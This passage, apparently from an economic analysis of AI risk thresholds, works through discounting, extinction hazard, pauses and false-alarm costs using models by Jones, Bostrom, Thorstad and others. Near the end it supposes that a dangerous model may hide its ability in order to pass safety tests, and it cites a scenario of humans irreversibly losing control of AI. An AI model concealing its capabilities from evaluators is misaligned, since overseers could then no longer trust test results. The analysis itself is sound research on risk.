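If nobody ever lifts the restriction, everyone might be slightly worse off forever. If each later generation loses as much wellbeing as the present one, the total loss is also M times the loss to present people, so M cancels and K stays at 40 whatever the discount rate.

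However, a permanent loss of income does not always reduce wellbeing by the same amount each year. If η is 1, losing 1% of income hurts equally at any income. If η is 2 and incomes grow by 2% a year, the same 1% loss hurts half as much after 35 years. The multiplier on the false alarm is then (m + r + g)/(r + g). With m at 2.5% and g at 2%, it never exceeds 2.25.

Medical progress can fall into either group. If a false alarm delays a cure by a month, some people alive today die, but later generations still get the cure. This cost is one-off, though it may be very large. If the cure never comes, mortality stays higher in every generation. With a fixed number of births per person, the population also grows more slowly forever, so the number of missing people keeps rising. If the cure would lower yearly mortality by a small amount Δ, it is worth NwΔ/(m + r)² to present people and NwΔ/r² to all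 generations, which is M² times as much. K therefore falls to 40/M.

In every row of this table, the false alarm costs present people $20 billion.

| Cost of a false alarm | q*, present people only | q*, r = 1% | q*, r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| A share of income forever, η = 2 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| A share of income forever, η = 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Higher mortality forever, fixed birth rate | 2.4% | 8% | 39% |

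The last row depends heavily on the assumption that the birth rate is fixed. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, better medicine raises the population to a new level, where it stays. The multiplier is then M, and the threshold remains 2.4%.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies a similar trade-off for AI as a whole. In the simpler of two models, society can run an AI that raises consumption at a yearly rate g but adds a yearly chance δ of extinction. It chooses in advance how many years, T, to run it. To keep the mathematics easy, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors consume c = c_0 × e^(gT) forever. Expected total wellbeing is

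e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ.

Running the AI slightly longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × (N/ρ) × v(c) ≤ g × (N/ρ), where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain from growth. Both are measured in years of consumption, as is v(c), the value of a year of life. N/ρ appears on both sides and cancels, so neither population size nor pure time preference affects the decision. Society should stop when v(c) reaches g/δ.

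For the United States, Jones values a year of life at $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at $40,000, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption (v is about 6). If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| η | Consumption rises by a factor of | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
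| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

When η is 1, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises so slowly that people must become 55 times richer before it reaches 10. When η is 2, it rises almost in proportion to income, and a 57% gain is enough. At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Doubling the assumed risk from 1% to 2% can therefore reduce the time society should run the AI from 40 years to zero, while changing the discount rate has no effect.

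Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, points out that population growth directly offsets extinction risk in this model. If the AI also made the population grow by 1% a year, a 2% yearly risk would count as 1%, and with an η of 1 it would again be best to run the AI for 40 years.

Houlden also adds a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The discount rate does matter here, because the pause delays the benefits without destroying them. With 30% growth from AI, the pause improved total wellbeing only when η was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. The best case gained 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, and some other cases lost about 0.4%. At higher values of η, society runs the AI only briefly, which is probably why making it slightly safer was not worth the wait.

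### When AI also lowers mortality

In Jones's second model, which adds births and deaths, growth happens over time. Society either adopts the AI permanently or never uses it, and adoption carries a single, immediate chance of extinction. The *extinction-risk cutoff* is the highest chance of extinction at which adoption is still the better choice.

If b is the birth rate and m the mortality rate, the population grows at b − m a year. On the total view, this growth offsets pure time preference, so the future loses weight at the rate ρ − b + m. With an η of 2 and today's consumption set to 1, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Adding up over all future years gives

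value without AI = 7/(ρ − b + m) − 1/(ρ − b + m + g)

value with unlimited growth = 7/(ρ − b + m).

The cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of the first value to the second. Without AI, growth is 2% and mortality is 1%. AI either leaves mortality at 1% or halves it to 0.5%.

| | ρ − b = 1% | ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| Value without AI | 325 | 1,234 |
| Value with AI, mortality unchanged | 350 | 1,273 |
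| Cutoff | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Value with AI, mortality halved | 467 | 14,000 |
| Cutoff | 30.4% | 91.2% |

If mortality doesn't change, less discounting is a reason for more caution. Ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling of 7 anyway, since the gap halves every 35 years. Infinite consumption mostly gives people sooner what they would have had later. Less discounting raises the value of getting it early from 25 to 39, but it more than triples the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

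If AI halves mortality, discounting the future less justifies far less caution. In the first column, AI lowers the rate at which the future loses weight from 2% to 1.5%, a modest change. In the second, it lowers the rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future eleven times as valuable. Bounded wellbeing doesn't limit this gain, because the gain comes from more years of life and more people, which the model doesn't cap.

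Much of the 91.2% comes from assuming a fixed birth rate. Halving mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, so after a thousand years it is about 150 times as large as it would have been. Jones addresses this with an example in which the same number of people are born each year. With no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, so the cutoff is a 50% chance of extinction. If people instead face a constant risk of death that AI halves, the cutoff is 25% at a discount rate of 1% and 45% at 0.1%. Even without runaway population growth, less discounting raises the cutoff, but never above 50%.

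These cutoffs also come from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, but a false alarm usually leads to a delay, after which society can adopt a safer version. Jones accepts that waiting may be better while safety work is still lowering the risk. In the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse would need a lower cutoff.

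### Tolerable risk without longer lives

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question about AI that can do all economically valuable work. They compare 1.75% growth without it to much faster growth with it, leave mortality unchanged, and calculate the largest immediate chance of extinction worth accepting. With 30% growth from AI, the results are:

| | ρ = 3% | ρ = 0.2% |
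|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 45% | 88% |
| η = 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.08% |

*Thresholds for Catastrophic AI Capabilities* says that a more patient society would accept a higher risk, but this is true only of the first row, where η is 1. In that case, wellbeing has no ceiling, and the gap between a society growing at 30% and one growing at 1.75% widens every year. Less discounting gives more weight to the years when the gap is largest. When η is 1.5, wellbeing has a ceiling, as in Jones's example with an η of 2.

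The 0.28% comes more from an extreme value of life than from the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would put subsistence at about a dollar a year. At an η of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Replacing this with Jones's figure of 6 raises the tolerable risk to 16% at a ρ of 3%, and to 4.3% at a ρ of 0.2%. A lower discount rate still supports more caution, but it no longer follows that almost no risk is acceptable.

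They also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after a long period of growth. With an η of 1.5, adopting it is worthwhile if extinction is at least 196 years away at a ρ of 3%, or about 3,570 years away at 0.2%. With an η of 1, the minimums are 42 and 267 years. For both values of η, less discounting favors caution when the benefits come before the catastrophe.

### Counting only people now alive

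A person-affecting view makes a missed capability count as less harmful, as described in the previous section. It can also make a false alarm count as more harmful, because people who die while waiting for a cure never benefit from it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this means for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

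(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If the AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

Pure time preference lowers the cutoff, because most of the gain lies centuries ahead. At a constant yearly mortality m, the discounted value of a remaining life is proportional to 1/(ρ + m). If m0 is mortality before launch (1/40) and m1 mortality afterwards (1/1,400), the cutoff becomes

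1 − (ρ + m1) / (ρ + m0).

The table applies this formula, which is a calculation from Bostrom's set-up and not a result in the paper.

| ρ | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1.5% | 61% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 5% | 32% |

Less discounting thus argues for taking more risk, even though the calculation gives no weight to anyone not yet born.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the AI safer. If the chance of catastrophe falls at a yearly rate a, the best time to launch is when it has dropped to

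(m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + a).

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year (*a* = 0.105), the best policy without discounting is to wait eight months and launch at a risk of 18.6%. With a discount rate ρ of 3%, the best policy is to wait 2.6 years and launch at 15.1%. The wait is longer with discounting because someone who cares less about the distant future has more reason to protect the next few decades.

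But the effect of discounting can reverse if life after launch is also much better. Discounting still shrinks the value of the extra centuries, which favours waiting. It also makes people impatient for the better life to start, which favours launching. If wellbeing per year is w0 before launch and w1 after it, Bostrom's equations imply that discounting favours an earlier launch when

w1/w0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/a.

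In the example, impatience shortens the best wait only if life after launch is at least 1.23 times as good as life before it. If it is twice as good, the best wait is about six months without discounting, and at a ρ of 3% it is best to launch immediately. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, life must become at least 3.4 times as good for impatience to shorten the wait. Impatience can't have this effect when the choice is between launching now and never, because there is no wait to shorten.

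Bostrom's figures probably overstate how many people would die during a short wait. A constant annual mortality of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but the paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the population. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so they come later than the model assumes. If mortality stayed at 0.78%, the best policy in the undiscounted example would be to wait about 11 years and launch at a risk of 6%. The best wait is somewhere between eight months and 11 years, because mortality among people now alive will rise as they age.

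In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the AI exists and researchers can study it directly. The best pause at that point is often a few months or years. Bostrom then adds tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. With these tests, launching early after repeated passes and later after failures is better than fixing a date in advance. This gives a developer considering designation a reason to let the length of a delay depend on further results.

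### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, regards the argument as reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom's paper never mentions.

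Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means promoting a bold claim, in this case that humanity should hurry, and retreating when challenged to a modest one, that a person-affecting view has certain implications.

In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that the person-affecting view is not a complete account of what matters. He says it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a moral parliament, and that working out its implications is ordinary philosophy. He adds that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

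This is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to use 97% as a guide to policy. Many people alive today want humanity to continue, and an account of their interests should include that. One critic reworked the model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the undiscounted example, this modest altruism lengthens the wait from eight months to almost 11 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

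Concern for living relatives makes less difference. The paper argues that grandparents may want a later launch to help their grandchildren, while grandchildren may want an earlier one to help their grandparents.

Other critics object that the calculation assumes nothing is worse than dying, although a badly aligned AI, or people who control a well-aligned one, could keep others in lasting misery. They also object that it considers only average life expectancy. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of people who die, not only for the chance that everyone does. Hardly anyone would accept an AI that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years, but on that reading the rule would permit it, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56.

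Superintelligence may also not be the only way to live much longer. Critics complained that Bostrom treats other medical progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but considers progress so far slow. In one of the paper's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Less capable AI might produce such medicine. In that case, fewer people would die because of a delay to superintelligence, but more would die because of a false alarm about the less capable AI.

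### Delay and the long future

Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives weight to all possible future people and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On this view, even a very long delay in developing technology can in theory be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, it would lose about a billionth of its future to a one-year delay. A delay of up to 10 million years would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

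The two papers are compatible. Someone who dies during a ten-year delay loses the whole benefit of the technology, while humanity gets the same benefit ten years late.

Discounting increases the loss from that delay. Postponing the entire future by a year reduces its value by about 1% at a discount rate of 1%, but by only 0.1% at a rate of 0.1%. On the total view, a lower rate is therefore a reason to accept delays, but not a permanent ban, which would deprive every later generation of the benefits.

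### Anthropic's six-week delay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident or test result had prompted the delay, but it postpones the model's benefits in the same way a designation would.

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies 7.1 million deaths in six weeks, or 0.09% of everyone alive. If the delay really caused that many deaths, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 1,100 to benefit present people. Each further week would add 1.2 million deaths.

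The number of lives lost to the delay would almost certainly be much lower than 7.1 million. That figure is based on the assumptions that the next model would lead to the end of all death and that the six-week delay would postpone this by a full six weeks. But new treatments need trials and take years to reach most of the world, and some people would still die even in Bostrom's scenario. Other companies are still training models, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If medical benefits were delayed by the same amount, at most 340,000 to 510,000 lives would be lost.

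Counting future people lowers the break-even cut in risk further, because extinction becomes M times as bad while a six-week delay barely affects later generations. Even if all 7.1 million deaths are counted against the delay, the break-even cut falls from 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 3,900 at a discount rate of 1%, and to 1 in 29,000 at 0.1%.

In the running example, a missed capability causes 800,000 expected deaths, as many as occur worldwide in five days. If a false alarm really led to 7.1 million deaths, K would be 0.11 and the threshold would be 90%, counting only present people. If instead the delay were two and a half days, with a 1% chance that the delayed model would have ended ordinary death, the expected loss would be 4,250 lives. That would add $4.25 billion to the original $20 billion, and the threshold would be 2.9%.

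## How long humanity can be expected to last

With no pure time preference, the future multiplier M had no limit under the total view, and the threshold fell to zero. That calculation assumed humanity would last forever if it survived this one catastrophe. But a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a different AI model could still end humanity later, so averting extinction today saves only the years before that happens.

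### Extinction hazard as a discount rate

Let h be the *background extinction hazard*, the yearly chance that humanity ends from causes other than the one being decided on. If h is constant, humanity has a chance of e^(−ht) of still existing in year t. Wellbeing in that year then counts for e^(−ρt) because of pure time preference and for e^(−ht) because it may never happen. The two rates simply add up, so the multiplier becomes

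M = 1 + m/(ρ + h).

Stern's rate of 0.1% a year was really a value of h, the extinction hazard. With ρ at zero, M is 26 at that hazard and 3.5 at a hazard of 1% a year.

The running example allows a shortcut. K is 40 × M and m is 2.5%, and 40 × 2.5% happens to be 1, so

K = 40 + 1/(ρ + h).

When ρ is zero, 1/h is the number of years humanity can expect to last. K is therefore 40 for the people now alive, plus 1 for each of those years. At an annual hazard of 0.1%, that is 1,000 years, so K is 1,040.

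The hazard matters much less to anyone who already discounts future wellbeing heavily. With a ρ of 1.5%, raising h from 0.1% to 1% lowers M only from 2.6 to 2.0.

### Estimates of the hazard

Natural causes are a small part of the risk of human extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. The estimate is based on the record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have survived.

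Estimates that include human causes are far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, or slightly more than 1% a year. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Those two figures have no time frame, so they can't be converted into yearly rates. All three estimates are individual opinions rather than survey results.

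Earlier estimates put the annual risk lower. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization a 50% chance of surviving the century, and in 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6. The table treats each estimate as a constant annual chance of extinction, with ρ set to zero.

| Estimate | Yearly hazard | Expected years left | M | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
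| Natural causes only | 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 | 21,750 | 0.0001% |
| Stern, 2006 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 26 | 0.1% |
| Ord, 2020 | 0.18% | 550 | 15 | 0.2% |
| Rees, 2003 | 0.69% | 144 | 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | 1.05% | 95 | 3.4 | 0.7% |

A developer using such figures has to avoid counting the same risk twice. The hazard h should include the risk from other companies' models and from later models, but not the avoidable 1 in 10,000 risk from the model being tested.

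### Why pessimism can lower the stakes

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high estimate of extinction risk is often a reason to value precautions less, though most people would conclude the opposite.

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v, and that each century carries the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

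v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r, so the gain is f × r × v/r = f × v. The gain doesn't depend on r because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future that survivors can expect. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

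A high starting risk lowers the value of reducing risk more when the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points. For example, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 100 times as much when the starting risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

The running example fixes the risk added by a missed capability at 1 in 10,000, so raising h from 0.1% to 1% lowers K from 1,040 to 140 and raises the threshold from 0.1% to 0.7%. However, a developer who thinks the world is ten times as dangerous may also think a missed capability is ten times as dangerous. If it adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, K is 10 × 140, or 1,400, and the threshold is 0.07%. Greater pessimism therefore hardly changes the decision if it applies to the model under test as well as to other dangers.

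Later centuries might be better or more populous than this one, which would make survival worth more. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk under that assumption, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Value of the Nth century from now | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows with N | 0.5 | 50 |
| Grows with N² | 4.5 | 49,950 |
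| Grows with N³ | 60.5 | 75 million |

Growth helps, but it helps optimists far more than pessimists, because pessimists don't expect humanity to see the best centuries.

Forecasts of an enormous future require a very low annual extinction risk, often without making this clear. A *Summary* of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* lists the handling of cumulative risk as the first mistake. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk of about 1 in 72 million a year, close to the rate of extinction-level asteroid impacts alone. Matheny's figure of $2.50 per life-year depends on a future of 1.6 million years, and likewise assumes that humans add almost nothing to the natural risk.

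### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk is high now but will fall. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, thinks humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it is powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so. If it survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

Thorstad accepts that this could make precautions enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk is 20% a century during the time of perils, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth the following number of centuries.

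| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. If the danger lasts for a weekend, surviving the weekend is worth a great effort. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

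The same holds in the running example. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year during the dangerous period and 0.01% a year afterwards. If the dangerous period lasts 50 years, humanity can expect about 6,100 more years and q* is 0.016%. If it lasts 500 years, humanity can expect about 170 more years and q* is 0.5%.

A danger can be severe without shrinking the future much, as long as it is brief. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI within 18 months. At that pace, the hazard is nearly 8% a month. But if the remaining 25% leads to a world with a hazard of 0.01% a year, the expected future is still about 2,500 years, and the threshold is 0.04%. (This treats a loss of control as the end of any future worth counting.)

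Whether the risk will fall is harder to establish. Pessimists think it is high because new technology is so destructive, and Thorstad points out that later technology will probably be more destructive still. Ord hopes that humanity will mature by becoming more united, patient and prudent. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a unified world would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk as each of them does. The first row of the table shows that even a twentyfold fall in the risk, from 20% to 1% a century, would not be enough.

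Settling other planets wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction much. It would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 a century. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered pathogen that could reach everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils by managing the other risks. If so, AI is both the main threat to a long future and the main hope for one, and a false alarm that delays it could prolong the dangerous period.

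### Growth and spending on safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. In their model, technology A grows at a steady rate g and sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, through bans or direct spending. The yearly hazard is

h = constant × A^α × x^β.

The number α sets how strongly better technology increases the danger, and β sets how strongly restraint reduces it. If β is no larger than α, people can stay safe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

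At first, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor enough that extra consumption matters more than a small cut in risk. The hazard therefore rises with technology. As people grow richer, another dollar benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner spends more and more on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call a rise followed by a fall a *Kuznets curve*, and have proposed one for pollution.

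Whether the hazard h falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of never destroying itself depends on η. Under the best policy, the wellbeing from consuming 1% more must equal the expected loss from the extra hazard. The gain from consumption is proportional to C^(1−η), and the loss is proportional to h times the value of the future. If η is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling and the value of the future levels off, so h must shrink at the same rate as C^(1−η). The total hazard over all time is then finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving. If η is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the total is infinite and extinction is eventually certain.

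In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, η is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and today's hazard is Stern's 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving its own technology. The hazard declines even though the planner discounts the future at 2% a year and so gives little weight to the distant future. With no pure time preference, and if survivors faced only the natural hazard, K would be at least 565,000.

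Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model in which consumption caused the risk, since most pessimists blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made technology the cause, and think the newer model withstands his criticism. The remaining objection is to the assumption of a planner, because each country would rather leave the cost to others, as with asteroid defence, and politicians think about the next election. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure and institutions as well as the technology.

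Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede the point and give an example. If safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of how fast technology advances, faster growth can turn a finite total risk into an infinite one, which makes extinction certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, with good policy, faster growth usually makes humanity safer because it shortens the dangerous period. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high.

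This could matter for false alarms. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, each extra day at today's level of technology adds a 1 in 365,000 chance of extinction. A missed capability adds a 1 in 10,000 chance, about 37 times as much. So if a false alarm delayed all technology by one day, K could not exceed about 37, no matter how long the future is, and the threshold could not fall below about 2.7%.

A false alarm usually delays one model, though, while most other technology carries on. The effect of a delay also depends on the source of the danger. Gan separates the risk of having a powerful model in the world, which builds up month by month, from the risk of moving to a stronger one. A delay adds months of the first risk without changing the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves favour well-targeted precautions and say their results are no argument against regulating risky technology.

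### The Paradox of Doom

If people discount the future by the risk of extinction, those who come to believe in that risk should care less about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that this weakens the incentive to prevent extinction, which makes extinction more likely.

The discount rate depends on whose wellbeing counts. A selfish person loses the future by dying, whether alone or with everyone else, so that person's discount rate is m + h, the rate of individual death plus the rate of human extinction. Someone who cares equally about descendants can discount less, because births replace deaths. For a family line or society of constant size, the rate is only h, because no births follow extinction. For society as a whole, this is the long-run rate. Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" case, in which births make up for only part of the loss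 because each child carries only half of a parent's genes.

In this table, m is 2.5%, and births offset half of mortality for the gene.

| Whose future | Discount rate | Expected years, h = 0.1% | Expected years, h = 1% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | m + h | 38 | 29 | −26% |
| A genetic lineage | m/2 + h | 74 | 44 | −40% |
| A dynasty or society | h | 1,000 | 100 | −90% |

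Taking extinction seriously thus discourages most the people who care most about later generations.

The paradox holds only for a cut in risk of a fixed size. If the hazard is ten times as high, there is also ten times as much of it to remove, so neither a selfish person nor society has less reason to act. Removing a tenth of one year's hazard gives a selfish person 1.4 expected days of life when h is 0.1%, and about 10 days when h is 1%. For society, it is worth 36.5 days in both cases, which is Thorstad's result.

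Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that a precaution would lower the hazard for years. A permanent fall in the annual hazard from 1% to 0.1% would add 900 years to society's expected survival. Warnings about extinction may therefore motivate people more when they include a workable plan.

### When the hazard is uncertain

Nobody knows whether the hazard will stay near 1% a year or fall far below it. Suppose that a developer with no pure time preference gives even odds to a constant hazard of 1% and one of 0.01%. M is 3.5 in the first case and 251 in the second, so

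M = (3.5 + 251) / 2 ≈ 127

K = 40 × 127 ≈ 5,090

q* ≈ 0.02%.

Averaging the two hazards first would give a hazard of 0.505% a year, an M of 6 and a threshold of 0.4%, which is about twenty times too high. The lower hazard dominates, as the low rate does in Weitzman's work on uncertain discount rates, and supplies almost 99% of the average M.

The hopeful case doesn't need to be likely.

| Chance that the hazard is 0.01% and not 1% | M | q* |
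|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 6 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 28 | 0.09% |
| 50% | 127 | 0.02% |

This weakens Thorstad's case against the time of perils hypothesis. He shows that the arguments for it are inconclusive, but the stakes are small only if one is nearly certain that humanity will never be safe. A pessimist who gives the hypothesis a 10% chance must still count a tenth of the value it implies. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, that tenth is worth 16 centuries, compared with 0.1 centuries if the risk never falls.

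Precautions do the most good in the hopeful case, where the risk of extinction is low, so acting on that case is not wishful thinking. But the threshold then depends on a guess about the risk thousands of years from now, and no test of a model can improve that guess. If the developer added a small chance that the risk is lower still, that chance would largely determine the threshold, and relying on tiny probabilities raises further problems.

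### Whether the effects last

Even if humanity has a long future, people today may be unable to affect it predictably. Political experts' forecasts become much less accurate within about five years, and hardly anyone has foreseen the effects of their actions centuries later. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney works out how much this unpredictability weakens the case for *longtermism*, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.

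Tarsney treats fading effects as another discount rate. An action that saves humanity from extinction stops making a difference once a later event makes the outcome the same with or without it. Another catastrophe might destroy humanity, or a new intelligent species might have taken humanity's place if it had gone extinct. If such events happen at a yearly rate r, the action still matters in year t with probability e^(−rt).

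Tarsney tests longtermism by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. The money could buy about 10,000 years of healthy life through public health programmes in poor countries, or it could raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion through work on existential risk. Tarsney reaches the second figure, which is deliberately low, by assuming that all human labour for a thousand years could raise that chance by one percentage point and that $1 million buys a proportional share of the labour.

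A note in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* puts the break-even rate at about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% a century. Below that rate, reducing existential risk does more good. The figure assumes that humanity spreads through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, with about 300 million people around each star. If 10 billion people stayed on Earth instead, the same method would require a rate below 1 in 50 million a year. Hubinger's estimate is about 80 times the higher rate but contradicts neither, because Tarsney's rate applies only after the first thousand years.

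In the running example, designating a dangerous model costs $20 billion and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, which makes it 250,000 times as effective per dollar as Tarsney's $1 million. The lives of present people also justify designation at any q above 2.4%, so doubts about the far future affect only how far below 2.4% the threshold should fall.

Those doubts apply less to extinction, which lasts without anyone having to maintain it, whereas a new law or institution may not outlast its founders. If another intelligent species would take 10 million years to evolve, that possibility adds only 1 in 10 million to the yearly rate, which is negligible compared with any current estimate of h. Predicting that a pandemic would leave no survivors is also easier than predicting politics in the year 3000. How long humanity would last if it survived remains uncertain, but h already covers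 that.

The same exception does not apply to the future benefits lost through a false alarm. In the earlier example, a restriction reduced everyone's wellbeing by a constant share forever, so M cancelled and the threshold stayed at 2.4%. But the loss may end, because later governments can lift restrictions and other companies can build similar models. If it has a 5% chance of ending each year and h is 0.1%, counting future generations multiplies the loss from a false alarm by only 1.5 but still multiplies the loss from extinction by 26. K is then about 700 and the threshold is 0.14%.

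## Problems with letting very large or infinite stakes decide

In the running example, K is 40 × M, so q* falls as the estimate of humanity's future grows. If M has no limit, q* is zero, and the developer designates every model it builds, whatever the test results.

### When tests stop mattering

Testing becomes useless long before M is infinite. If experts initially think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, as before, the developer can skip designation only if the test result is at least K/4 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one.

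No real test can completely rule out that a model is dangerous, because someone may have set the test up badly or the model may have hidden its ability. If a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing for such reasons, a harmless model is at most 1,000 times as likely to pass.

| M | q* | How many times likelier a pass must be from a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 10 |
| 26 | 0.1% | 260 |
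| 100 | 0.025% | 1,000 |
| 25,000 | 0.0001% | 250,000 |

Once M exceeds 100, no test result can change the decision in this example, so the developer might as well save the cost of testing. An M of 100 requires a background hazard of about 0.025% a year, which gives humanity roughly 4,000 more years. Some analysts count a much longer future. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* uses a discount rate of zero in its main case and a time horizon on the scale of a million years. If humanity were certain to last a million years unless this model ended it, M would be 25,000.

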